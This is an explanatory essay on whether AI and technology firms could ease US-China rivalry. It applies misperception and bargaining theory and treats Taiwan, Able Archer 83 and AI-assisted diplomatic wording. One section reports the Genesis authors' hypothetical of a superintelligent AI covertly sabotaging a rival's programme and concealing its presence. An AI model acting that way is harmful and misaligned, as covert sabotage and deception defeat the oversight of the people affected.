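# Could AI and large technology firms ease great-power rivalry through better diplomacy?

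## What is the hope, and what does it assume?

A great power is a state strong enough that other states must plan around it. The chief great powers today are the United States and China, which compete over military strength, trade, allies and technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Some statesmen and technologists hope that AI could make this rivalry less dangerous by helping each government understand the other's intentions and find settlements that human negotiators miss. They think the companies that build AI could help, since these companies own the systems and do business across borders. Sceptics expect governments to use AI to gather power and compete harder. They also argue that governments with opposed aims will stay opposed even if they understand each other well.

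### Why rivals frighten each other

Suppose a country builds missile defences because its leaders fear a small attack from a third state. Generals in a rival country notice that if the first country destroyed most of their missiles in a surprise attack, its interceptors might stop the rest. So the rival builds more missiles, and officials in the first country take these as proof of hostility. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safe makes another feel less safe, even if neither wants war. This can happen without anyone being foolish, because interceptors can serve both purposes and the generals cannot tell the motive from the hardware.

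A misperception, or wrong belief about another state's intentions or strength, can start a security dilemma or make one worse. In May 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, said that the United States and China had each "convinced themselves that the other represents a strategic danger", as Fortune (2023) reported. The phrase leaves open whether either of them was wrong. Much of the argument about AI and diplomacy depends on whether the danger is real, because if it is, there is no misperception to correct.

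Governments try to calm such fears through reassurance, meaning words or acts meant to convince a rival that they do not intend to attack or exploit it. During the Cold War they developed tools for this called confidence-building measures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists dialogue, norm-building and possible agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems as measures that could help even the United States and China, because both want to avoid an accidental war.

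Calibrated diplomacy means fitting each statement, concession or warning to how the other side will understand it, which makes reassurance work better. Before announcing anything, the government with the missile defences might consider how the rival's planners will count the interceptors, then choose a number and a site that plainly could not stop a large arsenal. Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, recommended something close to this in *The Age of AI*, an earlier book with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. According to Gardels's summary in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, they advised leaders of rival nations to speak regularly and work out where their military doctrines correspond, so that each knows the other's motives and red lines.

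Human diplomats can follow that advice on their own, but language models have since emerged. These AI systems learn from large amounts of text to write, answer and act through words. Diplomacy consists largely of words, so they can take part in it at many points. AI-mediated communication is any exchange between states in which an AI system drafts, translates, interprets, simulates or mediates. A foreign ministry might have a model translate a rival's communiqué and explain an ambiguous phrase, or play the rival's foreign minister so that officials can try out a proposal before sending it. Williams (2026), in *How AI Is Changing War and Peace*, includes scenario planning, consultations and ceasefire monitoring among the ways AI can support peace negotiations.

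### The hope in its best-known form

Kissinger and Schmidt returned to the subject in *Genesis* (2024), written with Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former chief research and strategy officer. The book came out in November, a year after Kissinger died. *Foreign Affairs* published an essay by the three that same month, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

In their essay, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie suggest that AI, being free of fear and favour, might bring objectivity to strategic decisions. They hope it could then do more than lay out trade-offs. Ideally, it would reconcile competing interests by finding solutions that are best for the whole world, looking further ahead and with greater precision than people can. They write that machines that negotiate peace "might help clarify, or even surmount, traditional dilemmas". Elsewhere they imagine machines that never go to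 war and instead arrange immediate, carefully divided transfers of territory. In the same passage, they allow that machines that put an outcome above individual lives might start bloody wars of attrition.

They also offer a reason why governments would go along. The three suggest that, just as people readily see that a couple in a bitter divorce needs a mediator, people may accept that in matters of security the impartiality of "a mechanical third party" is better than the self-interest of a human. Human selfishness would make this easier to accept, since each side knows it cannot trust the other to be fair.

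This claim goes further than the idea that AI could help governments communicate more clearly. Clearer communication alone would leave two governments wanting what they wanted before. The machine in the essay finds terms under which their aims no longer conflict, and the rivals accept those terms because they trust their source. Other writers make the smaller claim. Writers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe a world in which officials test their moves against AI avatars of foreign leaders, and suggest that better understanding and less uncertainty could bring an era of transparency and stability. Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, expects decision-makers to benefit from AI in the end, despite the current worry about disinformation.

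Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie do not explain how a machine would find a settlement, or who would build it and define a good outcome for it. A reviewer on LessWrong, in *Book review*, also found their book "frustratingly abstract and vague" about the effects of AI. The two surviving authors had a stake in the industry. *Book Launch* (2024), an announcement from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduced Mundie as an adviser to OpenAI, and in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, Schmidt disclosed an investment in Anthropic. None of this shows that the hope is mistaken, but most of the argument for it has yet to be made.

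### What the same authors fear

Most of the essay suggests that AI would worsen rivalry. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie write that "an existential security dilemma awaits". They reason that whoever first got superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system more intelligent than a human, would naturally want to stop anyone else from getting it. Each contender would assume that its rival was thinking the same way, and so would have reason to move early. Short of war, a superintelligent system could sabotage the competing programme. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm uncovered in 2010, which reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. An AI saboteur could also hide its presence, leaving the other side's scientists to follow false leads.

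Secrecy makes all this harder to manage. The authors expect companies and countries to stop publishing AI research, partly to keep it from malicious users and partly to hide how fast they are moving. Some might publish false results and use AI to make them convincing. Silence can also reveal a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on atomic fission, and correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb. But a government that learned of a rival's AI programme would still struggle to tell who was ahead, because larger models do not always beat smaller ones and a sudden breakthrough could change who leads. Leaders in that position would assume the worst and put speed and secrecy before safety.

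They predict that AI will make weapons so precise and powerful that the main question in war will become what an adversary intends to do, rather than what it can do. If they are right, governments will most need to know each other's intentions when they have the most reason to hide their own.

The essay also considers whether the companies that own AI could gather "totalizing social, economic, military, and political power", form alliances with one another and take over functions of the state. According to the essay, governments already promote their home firms abroad while answering to citizens who distrust monopolies, and they probably cannot keep doing both. *AI at the Crossroads of Geopolitics and Governance*, Coleman's review of the book, calls this part perhaps the book's most compelling and asks whether such corporations now count as quasi-sovereign. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*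 reports that the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Companies with such resources would bring their own interests to any diplomacy they took part in.

### The case against

*Genesis* includes proposals for governments, and critics have mostly focused on these. Mitchell Reiss, a former US diplomat, describes two of them: a supranational body to license AI facilities, and a protocol for the United States and China to manage AI's dangers together. Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, asks how the licensing body would secure compliance and punish violators, and why other states would accept permanent junior status under a deal between Washington and Beijing. He judges that the proposals "fall miles short", though he finds it hard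 to see much more progress coming. He also credits Kissinger with knowing that technology alone could not overcome mistrust among states.

*Read* (2025), an unsigned set of reading notes on the book, states the objection more generally. It says that much of the framework rests on "international collaboration, restraint, and goodwill", and that rivalry and mistrust shape world politics at least as much. It still grants the proposals a place among a wider set of tools. An anonymous blog carries little authority, but a plan that works only among governments already disposed to cooperate does not help much with governments that are not. *Genesis* does recognize the difficulty. Reiss notes that it expects the task to take "a Herculean effort" and gives the world a decade at most.

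Sceptics also expect governments to use AI to get stronger. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) describes the AI race as a layer on top of the existing order, because AI needs enormous infrastructure, investment and skilled labour, and the existing superpowers hold most of these. Official policy fits that view. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, reports that the US Department of War's AI strategy makes AI a central pillar of national power, and interprets the strategy as a deliberate joining of military, economic and geopolitical aims. It treats diplomacy as one more area in which AI gives the state leverage.

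Schmidt told a Harvard audience in November 2024 that a lead in AI of even a few months can grow, because better AI speeds up work on the next system. At the same event, the political scientist Graham Allison warned that a country that feared permanent disadvantage might strike first, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). Clearer information would not help in that case, because a government that knew its rival was about to gain a permanent lead would have more reason to attack than one that was unsure.

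Some disputes have little to do with misunderstanding. China regards Taiwan as a breakaway province, and the United States has signalled that it would aid the island against an invasion. Even a perfect translation of both positions could leave the dispute unresolved.

Kissinger had a different reason for thinking that war was avoidable, one that does not depend on AI as a mediator. Fortune reported that he told his interviewers in 2023 that powers like the United States and China had historically ended up at war, but that nuclear weapons and AI had changed the circumstances. In this argument, AI is a shared danger that gives both sides a motive for restraint. Schmidt and Allison looked for similar common ground when they proposed that both countries keep decisions about weapons in human hands. Talks between governments about the risks of AI, such as those the United States and China held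 in 2024, can succeed without a machine taking part, and can fail for reasons unrelated to whether machines make good mediators.

### Four assumptions

The hope in its full form requires four things to be true, but a more modest version could require less. For instance, even if misunderstanding causes only a small part of the rivalry, a better translation at the right moment might still stop an accident from becoming a war.

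1. Much of the rivalry comes from misreading. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie lean this way when they blame culture, history, communication and perception for the suspicion among today's major powers. If Washington and Beijing arm mainly because each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations, better communication removes a cause of the arming. If they want incompatible things, it removes much less. Bargaining theory, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal, adds that two governments can understand each other and still fight because neither trusts the other to keep its word.

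2. AI reads and conveys intentions better than people now do. The standard is present practice, which is often poor, so a system could meet it and still make mistakes. The difficulty lies in what the system has to work with. A model that learns about a government from its public statements learns whatever deception those statements contain. Governments would also adapt. The writers at the Belfer Center who imagined an era of transparency saw that leaders whose plans had become predictable might find new ways to mask them and achieve surprise.

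3. Rivals would believe what AI conveys. The comparison with divorce is weakest here, because a divorce mediator works for neither spouse. Schmidt and Allison called the United States and China the two AI superpowers, so the most capable mediator would probably come from a company under the authority of one of the parties. A Chinese official who doubts an American ambassador has the same grounds for doubting an American model. The Cold War is a mixed precedent. Gardels attributes the superpowers' confidence in each other's intentions partly to constant contact between leaders, and partly to arms agreements that counted warheads and launchers, with surveillance to check the count. Better conversation could supply only the contact. Software is also much harder to count than missiles.

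4. Governments and firms want to use AI this way. Clarity is not always in a government's interest. American presidents have for decades left it partly open what they would do if China attacked Taiwan, hoping to deter Beijing without emboldening Taipei, and a machine that made their intentions plain would undo the policy. As for the firms, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, once suggested that AI could contribute to enormous advances in global peace. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalls that suggestion and now calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

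## How much of the rivalry comes from misunderstanding?

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways a wrong belief about a rival can lead to war, and the two call for opposite policies.

In the spiral model, two states with fairly small differences each see the other as dangerous. One makes a threat, expecting better behaviour. The other, frightened or angry, arms itself, and the first state concludes that it was too mild. In the deterrence model, one state really is an aggressor. Its rival offers concessions to satisfy it, but the aggressor sees these as weakness and demands more. When the rival finally says it will concede no more, the aggressor does not believe it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, concludes that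 conciliation is safer in a spiral and threats are safer against an aggressor.

A government that misjudges what its rival wants makes matters worse. Jervis (1988) wrote in *War and Misperception* that supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about the intentions of the particular state in question. The same is true of the American debate about China. In *Assumption #1*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, Ashford (2021) criticizes US strategy for assuming that rivals are aggressive and revisionist when China's intentions are still an open question.

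### Do the mistakes cause the wars?

Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know that they mean no harm assume that everyone else knows it too. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on China's border with Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he assumed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility. Friendly acts also attract less notice than threatening ones. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Finland after the Second World War, and hardly anyone in the West drew a conclusion from it.

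Errors like these are the best reason to hope that AI could help. An adviser, human or machine, who did not share the government's flattering view of itself could have corrected Acheson with little more than a map.

But Jervis also asked which wars a more accurate view would have prevented, and his answers are less encouraging. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him sooner, while they had the advantage. The increasingly harsh threats that the United States and Japan exchanged during the 1930s mostly revealed an existing conflict, even though the exchange looks like a spiral. Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to letting Japan keep it. Jervis suspected that Germany would have gone to war in 1914 even if it had known in July that it would face Britain as well as France and Russia. He did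 think that Europe's rulers would have held back if they had known the war would last four years, but that was a mistake about war, which even a perfect understanding of the enemy's intentions would not have corrected.

A spiral of hostility can also develop without either state making a mistake. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes spirals caused by the security dilemma, in which a state knows that its precautions threaten another. The generals who worried about a rival's missile defences were right about what the interceptors could do.

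### Why a rival cannot simply ask

War destroys things that both sides value. So however strong each side is, some division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved that such a division exists under very broad conditions and asked why governments fail to find it. One answer is private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or aims that its rival does not. A simplified version of his model, with convenient numbers, shows how this can lead to war even when everyone is rational.

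Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 in a war. B's probability of winning a war is 0.4 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. Only B knows which it is, and A thinks B is weak with probability 0.7. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

- A weak B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from war, so it will settle for 0.3.
- A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and will settle for nothing less.
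- If A offers 0.5, it gets certain peace and keeps 0.5.
- If A offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when B is weak. When B is strong there is a war, worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A. On average A gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Since 0.58 is more than 0.5, A offers 0.3 and accepts a 30% risk of war. It makes this choice knowing the odds, without misjudging anything.

Now suppose A gets a report, from spies or a language model, on whether B is weak or strong, and the report is right 80% of the time. The gamble is worth taking only if B is more likely to be weak than strong. When the report is "strong", A's estimate that B is weak drops from 70% to about 37%, so A offers 0.5 and B accepts. When the report is "weak", the estimate rises to about 90% and A offers 0.3. War now happens only if B is strong and the report is wrong, which has a 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, chance.

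That is a large improvement, but it depends on how accurate the report is. If the report were right less than 70% of the time, A would still think B was probably weak after reading the answer "strong". A would make the same low offer as before, and the risk would stay at 30%.

It also depends on B not manipulating the report. A weak B gets 0.5 instead of 0.3 whenever the report is "strong", so it has good reason to stage impressive exercises, leak false figures, or tailor its public statements to the machine that will read them. If a weak B can make itself look exactly like a strong one, the report is equally likely to be "strong" for both. A then learns nothing from it and goes back to offering 0.3, and the risk of war returns to 30%. Even if a weak B can disguise itself in only one case out of four, A will make the low offer whatever the report, as long as A knows this.

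Fearon proved something similar about diplomatic statements that are cheap talk, meaning messages that can be sent without loss or commitment. In his model, B may announce whatever it likes about its vital interests before A makes a demand. If A demanded less after a tough announcement, every B, weak or strong, would make one, and A would have no reason to believe it. So A makes the same demand regardless of what B says, and the risk of war does not change. The proof covers a single bargain, and Fearon allows that a reputation from many similar dealings can make statements credible. He also cites economic models in which cheap talk credibly shows that somebody is serious about negotiating.

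He found the same thing in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that his country would not stand for military action against Serbia. The warning was clear and true, but three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans understood the warning but thought Russia would give it whether or not it intended to fight, so a better translation would not have helped.

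Secret access to a rival's real deliberations might reveal its intentions, but the evidence becomes less reliable if the rival knows about the access. Jervis mentions a crisis in the 1870s in which, according to one historian, even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet would have relaxed after reading the tsar's telegrams to his own ambassador. But if the tsar had known that the British could read them, he could have written them with British readers in mind. An AI system with access to both governments' files would have the same problem as soon as both governments knew about it.

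A costly signal works better than words because a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating it. To show resolve, a state must likewise do something that an irresolute state would avoid. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them. Some of these acts are dangerous. Mobilization is convincing because it makes war more likely, so a government may have to run a real risk of war to be believed.

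Two military staffs with the same facts can still disagree about who would win, because wars are complicated. Fearon suspected that such errors in analysis might explain more disagreements about relative strength than secrets do. He reasoned that if leaders mainly lacked facts about the enemy, an enemy's refusal to back down should make them less confident of victory, but he knew of no clear case in which it had. If he was right, a system that made both staffs better at forecasting could narrow the disagreement without revealing any secrets.

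Sometimes, though, a state can't correct a rival's misjudgment without revealing secrets. Before the war of 1904, the Russians were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, whose intelligence service was far better, thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise and would have gained by convincing the Russians of its strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

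None of this shows what share of a rivalry comes from ignorance. In the example, A makes the same offer with the same uncertainty every time and gets peace seven times out of ten. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 article by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Whether a particular dispute that meets those conditions ends in war is then a matter of chance.

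### Full information and still a war

A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and both know this. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets both prizes and reduces A's payoff by 0.1. A would win that war with probability 0.8, but B is growing stronger, and by the second period A's chance of winning a war will be 0.2. Both sides know all of this.

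War now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A. Today B can give A at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period B will give A only enough to stop it fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The best peace available to A is therefore worth 1.1, so A attacks. Both would be better off if B could bind itself to hand over slightly more than 0.5 in the second period, but by then B will be strong and will have no reason to do so.

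If A's later chance of winning falls only to 0.7, B will have to give it 0.6 in the second period. Peace can then be worth up to 1.6 to A, which is more than 1.5, so a deal is possible. With these numbers, war becomes unavoidable when A's later chance falls below 0.6.

Better information could lead to war here. A would make peace if it wrongly expected its chance of winning to fall only to 0.7, but it would go to war if it knew the chance would fall to 0.2. Inspectors would not solve the problem either, because by the time they could tell A that B had broken its promise, A would be too weak to do much about it.

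Fearon also found this reasoning in Germany's decisions of 1914. German leaders feared what Russia would do in the Balkans once its army had grown. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push further whatever its motives. He stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

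An advantage to striking first can also rule out a peaceful settlement. If A is likelier to win when it strikes first than when B does, and the difference is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, no division of the prize will keep both from attacking. The race to superintelligence that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie imagine would partly resemble this case. Fearon doubted that the extreme case occurs often, since European states had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914. He thought a first-strike advantage more often makes other causes of war harder to manage, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

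Some stakes also seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy city. Fearon considered this a possible but weak cause of war, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on something else. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. For example, two states could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots for the throne at the same odds that fighting would give them, but the loser could then go to war anyway. Powell also observes that missing information is often a poor explanation for long conflicts, presumably because each side learns how strong the other is by fighting. Missing information may similarly be a poor explanation for a rivalry that has gone on for decades, although governments change and have new secrets to keep.

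These results depend heavily on the cost of war. In the two-period example, if war cost A more than 0.6, A would rather take the first prize and get nothing afterwards than fight. A nuclear war would cost far more than anything either side could win, so the United States and China have strong reasons not to fight over a shift in power, even one they cannot bargain away. They may still compete over it in every other way. Jervis made a similar point about the Cold War. He found it hard to see how ordinary misjudgements could start a war that both sides knew would be ruinous, but he worried that in the last stage of a crisis, leaders might come to believe that war was inevitable and that striking first was the only way to limit the damage.

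### The scare of 1983

In November 1983 NATO held a command exercise, Able Archer 83, in which officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Under a programme called RYaN, Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, and Soviet planners had long thought that such an attack might begin under cover of an exercise.

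During Able Archer, the Soviet Union raised the alert of some of its air forces in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, and thought the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

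Some dispute that the danger was so great. American intelligence analysts concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real risk of imminent war, and the historian Simon Miles later reached a similar view after working in the archives of former Soviet allies.

If the alarming account is right, some people in Moscow feared a NATO attack that was not coming, which is the kind of misunderstanding that better communication is meant to fix. But an American message saying that this was only an exercise would have been weak evidence, since an attacker would have sent the same one. The decision not to raise the alert was stronger evidence, because a government about to attack would have wanted its forces ready. Even if everyone in Moscow had believed the message, the two alliances would still have faced each other in Germany with the same missiles and quarrels.

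### Can one government know what another intends?

John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers compete partly because they can never be sure of each other's intentions. Rosato defended this premise of uncertainty at length in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) and applied it to Washington and Beijing in a 2015 International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

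According to the brief, every way for one government to learn another's plans has limits. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force, and they can lie about them. The type of state is a poor guide to its aims. Historians with full access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Behaviour could reveal more, but great powers rarely disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, because disarming leaves them exposed. They also can't easily show good faith by buying only defensive weapons, since they need a mixture for different tasks, and states at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive.

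Rosato thinks a state's future intentions are even harder to know than its present ones, because new leaders come to power and current ones change their minds when the balance of power or technology changes. If he is right, AI cannot do much about the most important uncertainty, because it concerns decisions that nobody has made yet. He concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is "virtually inevitable" if China completes its rise.

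Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to him in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had each argued in earlier work that states can learn a good deal about one another's motives from actions that an aggressive state would be reluctant to take. For example, scrapping the tanks needed to invade a neighbour would force a country to abandon any plan to invade, but would be a small sacrifice for a country with no such plan. Observers should therefore become less afraid when they see the tanks scrapped, even though they cannot rule out a trick.

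The two camps differ partly over how sure a government must be that a rival is peaceful before cooperating with it. If the government would lose nine times as much by trusting a hostile rival as it would gain by cooperating with a peaceful one, it should cooperate only when it is at least 90% sure. If the possible loss and gain are equal, being more than 50% sure is enough. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, raised Rosato's worry about future leaders decades earlier but drew a less gloomy conclusion. He pointed out that states able to survive being cheated can wait and see, and that some states are much more able to do this than others. Rosato shows convincingly that governments cannot be certain about their rivals, but he does less to show that rivals need certainty in order to compete less.

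On 7 December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. This comes close to the kind of act Glaser and Kydd have in mind. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how American officials judged Soviet intentions in those years, as part of a study drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents.

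By mid-1988, President Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had already changed their minds about the Soviet Union. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections were major reasons, and both required sacrifices from the Soviet leadership. But Reagan also relied on his impressions from four summit meetings, and came to call Gorbachev a friend. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, met Gorbachev much less and never changed his view. In 1990 he wrote that neither the arms treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims.

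American intelligence agencies judged the Soviet Union by its weapons. Their estimates of the military balance did not change after the December announcement until late 1989, by which time the Soviet Union had begun to carry out the cuts. In an official estimate five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they still warned that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, might attack Western Europe without provocation.

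Costly signals did some of what Glaser and Kydd expect of them, but officials who saw the same acts reached opposite conclusions, depending on their existing beliefs and their jobs. Personal trust served Reagan well, but it is not a safe substitute for such signals. It badly misled Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister. Yarhi-Milo also describes him coming home from a meeting with Hitler in September 1938 with the impression that Hitler was a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

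An accurate AI summary of Soviet behaviour would probably not have changed Weinberger's mind, because he knew about the treaty and the withdrawal and did not think they counted. It might have helped the intelligence agencies more. They concentrated on weapons and rarely used Soviet behaviour as evidence of broader aims, so a system that considered both kinds of evidence could have drawn their attention to facts they were neglecting.

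Rosato disputes even this case. In a 2021 book, he argues that the Soviet Union and the United States still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage as the Cold War ended. He may well be right, but they could still have trusted each other enough to reduce their forces. That much trust would be a considerable achievement for Washington and Beijing.

### Taiwan

The dispute over Taiwan involves less misunderstanding than most, because officials on both sides know each other's laws on it well. Beijing wants unification, and a 2005 Chinese law authorizes "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out. A 1979 American law provides for selling Taiwan defensive arms and treats any attempt to decide its future by force as a grave concern.

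Beijing and Washington do lack some information about each other. Beijing does not know whether an American president would fight for Taiwan or how much damage the president would accept. Washington does not know when Chinese leaders would decide that peaceful unification had become impossible. These gaps are like those in the first worked example, and reliable answers could lower the risk of war by miscalculation. But both governments have reason to exaggerate their resolve, and the leaders themselves may not know what they would do.

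Commitment problems are at least as serious. Beijing has offered Taiwan a high degree of autonomy after unification, but many Taiwanese doubt it would last, especially since Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. No Chinese leader can bind the next one. An American president who promises not to support Taiwanese independence cannot bind later presidents either, so Beijing has to consider whether waiting will make unification harder.

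Taiwan is also a source of power. Forces based there could more easily reach the open Pacific, and its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Fearon describes the same difficulty in the Soviet-Finnish war of 1939. Stalin wanted some small islands near Leningrad, which he seems to have thought necessary for the city's defence. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

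For decades, Taiwan has governed itself without declaring independence, and Beijing has kept its claim to the island without enforcing it. All the parties have preferred this arrangement to war. It could break down if the military balance shifts quickly or if either government becomes convinced that the other is abandoning it. Better communication could help prevent false alarms, such as mistaking a military exercise for the start of an invasion. But if one side really were abandoning the arrangement, clearer information would let the other know sooner and might lead it to act sooner.

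## How could AI make a state's intentions clearer?

Suppose a navy plans ten days of exercises near a strait that a rival also patrols, and its government intends nothing more. The foreign ministry has to tell the rival this, and the rival has to decide whether to believe it. Optimists think AI could help the ministry word its message and let officials rehearse with a simulation of the rival's leaders. They think it could also help the rival see what the fleet is doing, show neighbouring states how a policy would affect them, and mediate broader disputes.

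### Wording the message

Officials draft a notice announcing "an exercise to restore freedom of navigation". They give it to a language model along with the rival's past statements, state media and responses to earlier exercises, and ask how the rival's naval staff will read it. The model predicts that "restore" will sound like an accusation. The draft also has no end date and omits the landing ships that the rival's satellites will see. The officials drop the word, add the dates, area and number of ships, and test the notice again. A model then translates it, a human translator checks the translation, and the ministry sends it.

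*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) reports that diplomats already use AI to adjust the tone of public statements and test their negotiating arguments. Slunkin, a former diplomat, also wants the US State Department to have its models scan what foreign ministries, leaders and state media say before the department settles the wording of a communiqué.

An example with invented numbers shows the limits of better wording. Suppose the rival's staff think there is a 5% chance that the exercise is cover for an attack, or odds of 1 to 19. If they believe a hostile state is three times as likely as a peaceful one to write "restore", reading that word raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Leaving the word out keeps the estimate at 5% but doesn't lower it, because an attacker could send the same polite notice. To lower it, the exercising country has to do something an attacker would avoid, such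 as leaving its landing ships in port, where satellites can see them. If the rival thinks a peaceful state is nine times as likely as an attacker to do that, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

A model that only edits a state's messages can remove the alarm caused by their wording. It would be more useful for the state to learn that its landing ships are what frighten the rival, but this would reduce the alarm only if the admirals agreed to leave the ships behind.

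Machine translation is less reliable than it seems. Slunkin notes that it is improving quickly in the most widely spoken languages, but rarer ones still need closer checking. Even in well-known languages, the quality of an AI system's output can depend on the language of its instructions. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-assisted talks among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. Before the talks, the researchers compared versions of their system with instructions and examples in English against versions with them in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic. In blind comparisons, native speakers preferred the output of the version in their own language every time. A ministry that uses English instructions to predict how Beijing will read a Chinese text may be getting a poorer answer than it would with Chinese instructions.

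In the same talks, Israeli participants said that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 would cross a red line. Others worried that this would forbid any discussion of why the attack had happened. The participants resolved the misunderstanding by defining "justifying" the attack as calling it morally right, and agreeing that explaining its causes was allowed. People worked this out in conversation, but testing the wording on a simulated reader might catch similar problems early.

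Negotiators sometimes want a phrase that each side can read in its own way. Dialogue Action's *New Directions in Mediation & Conflict Resolution* (2025), based on discussions with mediators, officials and technology companies, gives the example of the 1998 Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland, parts of which needed "creative ambiguity" before the parties could agree on a text. A tool that marked every phrase with two possible meanings would have marked those parts too, and its users would have had to judge when to ignore it.

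### Rehearsing with an imitation of a leader

The ministry would also like to know how the rival's defence minister will respond to the notice. Gerald McMahon, in the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (May 2024), suggests that officials could practise on avatars built from a counterpart's public statements, videos, writings, emails and phone calls, though spies would presumably have to obtain the emails and calls. The officials try a move, get a likely response, and try again. This reduces their uncertainty about how a particular person will react, which general knowledge of the rival's politics may not do.

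McMahon thought the technology might be far off, but the CIA was already building it. By January 2025 its analysts could talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report. The agency's chief technology officer praised the tool as quick and cheap to build, but that doesn't show whether the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would.

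It is hard to check how accurately an AI predicts a rival state's behavior, because there are few summits and fewer wars to test it against. A company that predicts what customers will buy can check its predictions against millions of sales. *Automatic Diplomatic* (2023), an essay on AI in great-power diplomacy, adds that lessons from those few summits and wars may no longer hold after technology and culture have changed. Slunkin imagines two AI agents negotiating with each other thousands of times, and the system then reporting to diplomats that a certain package of offers raises the chance of a deal by 34%. But that figure would describe only the simulated talks. If the AI imitated the rival wrongly in the same way each time, more runs would make the figure more precise but no more accurate.

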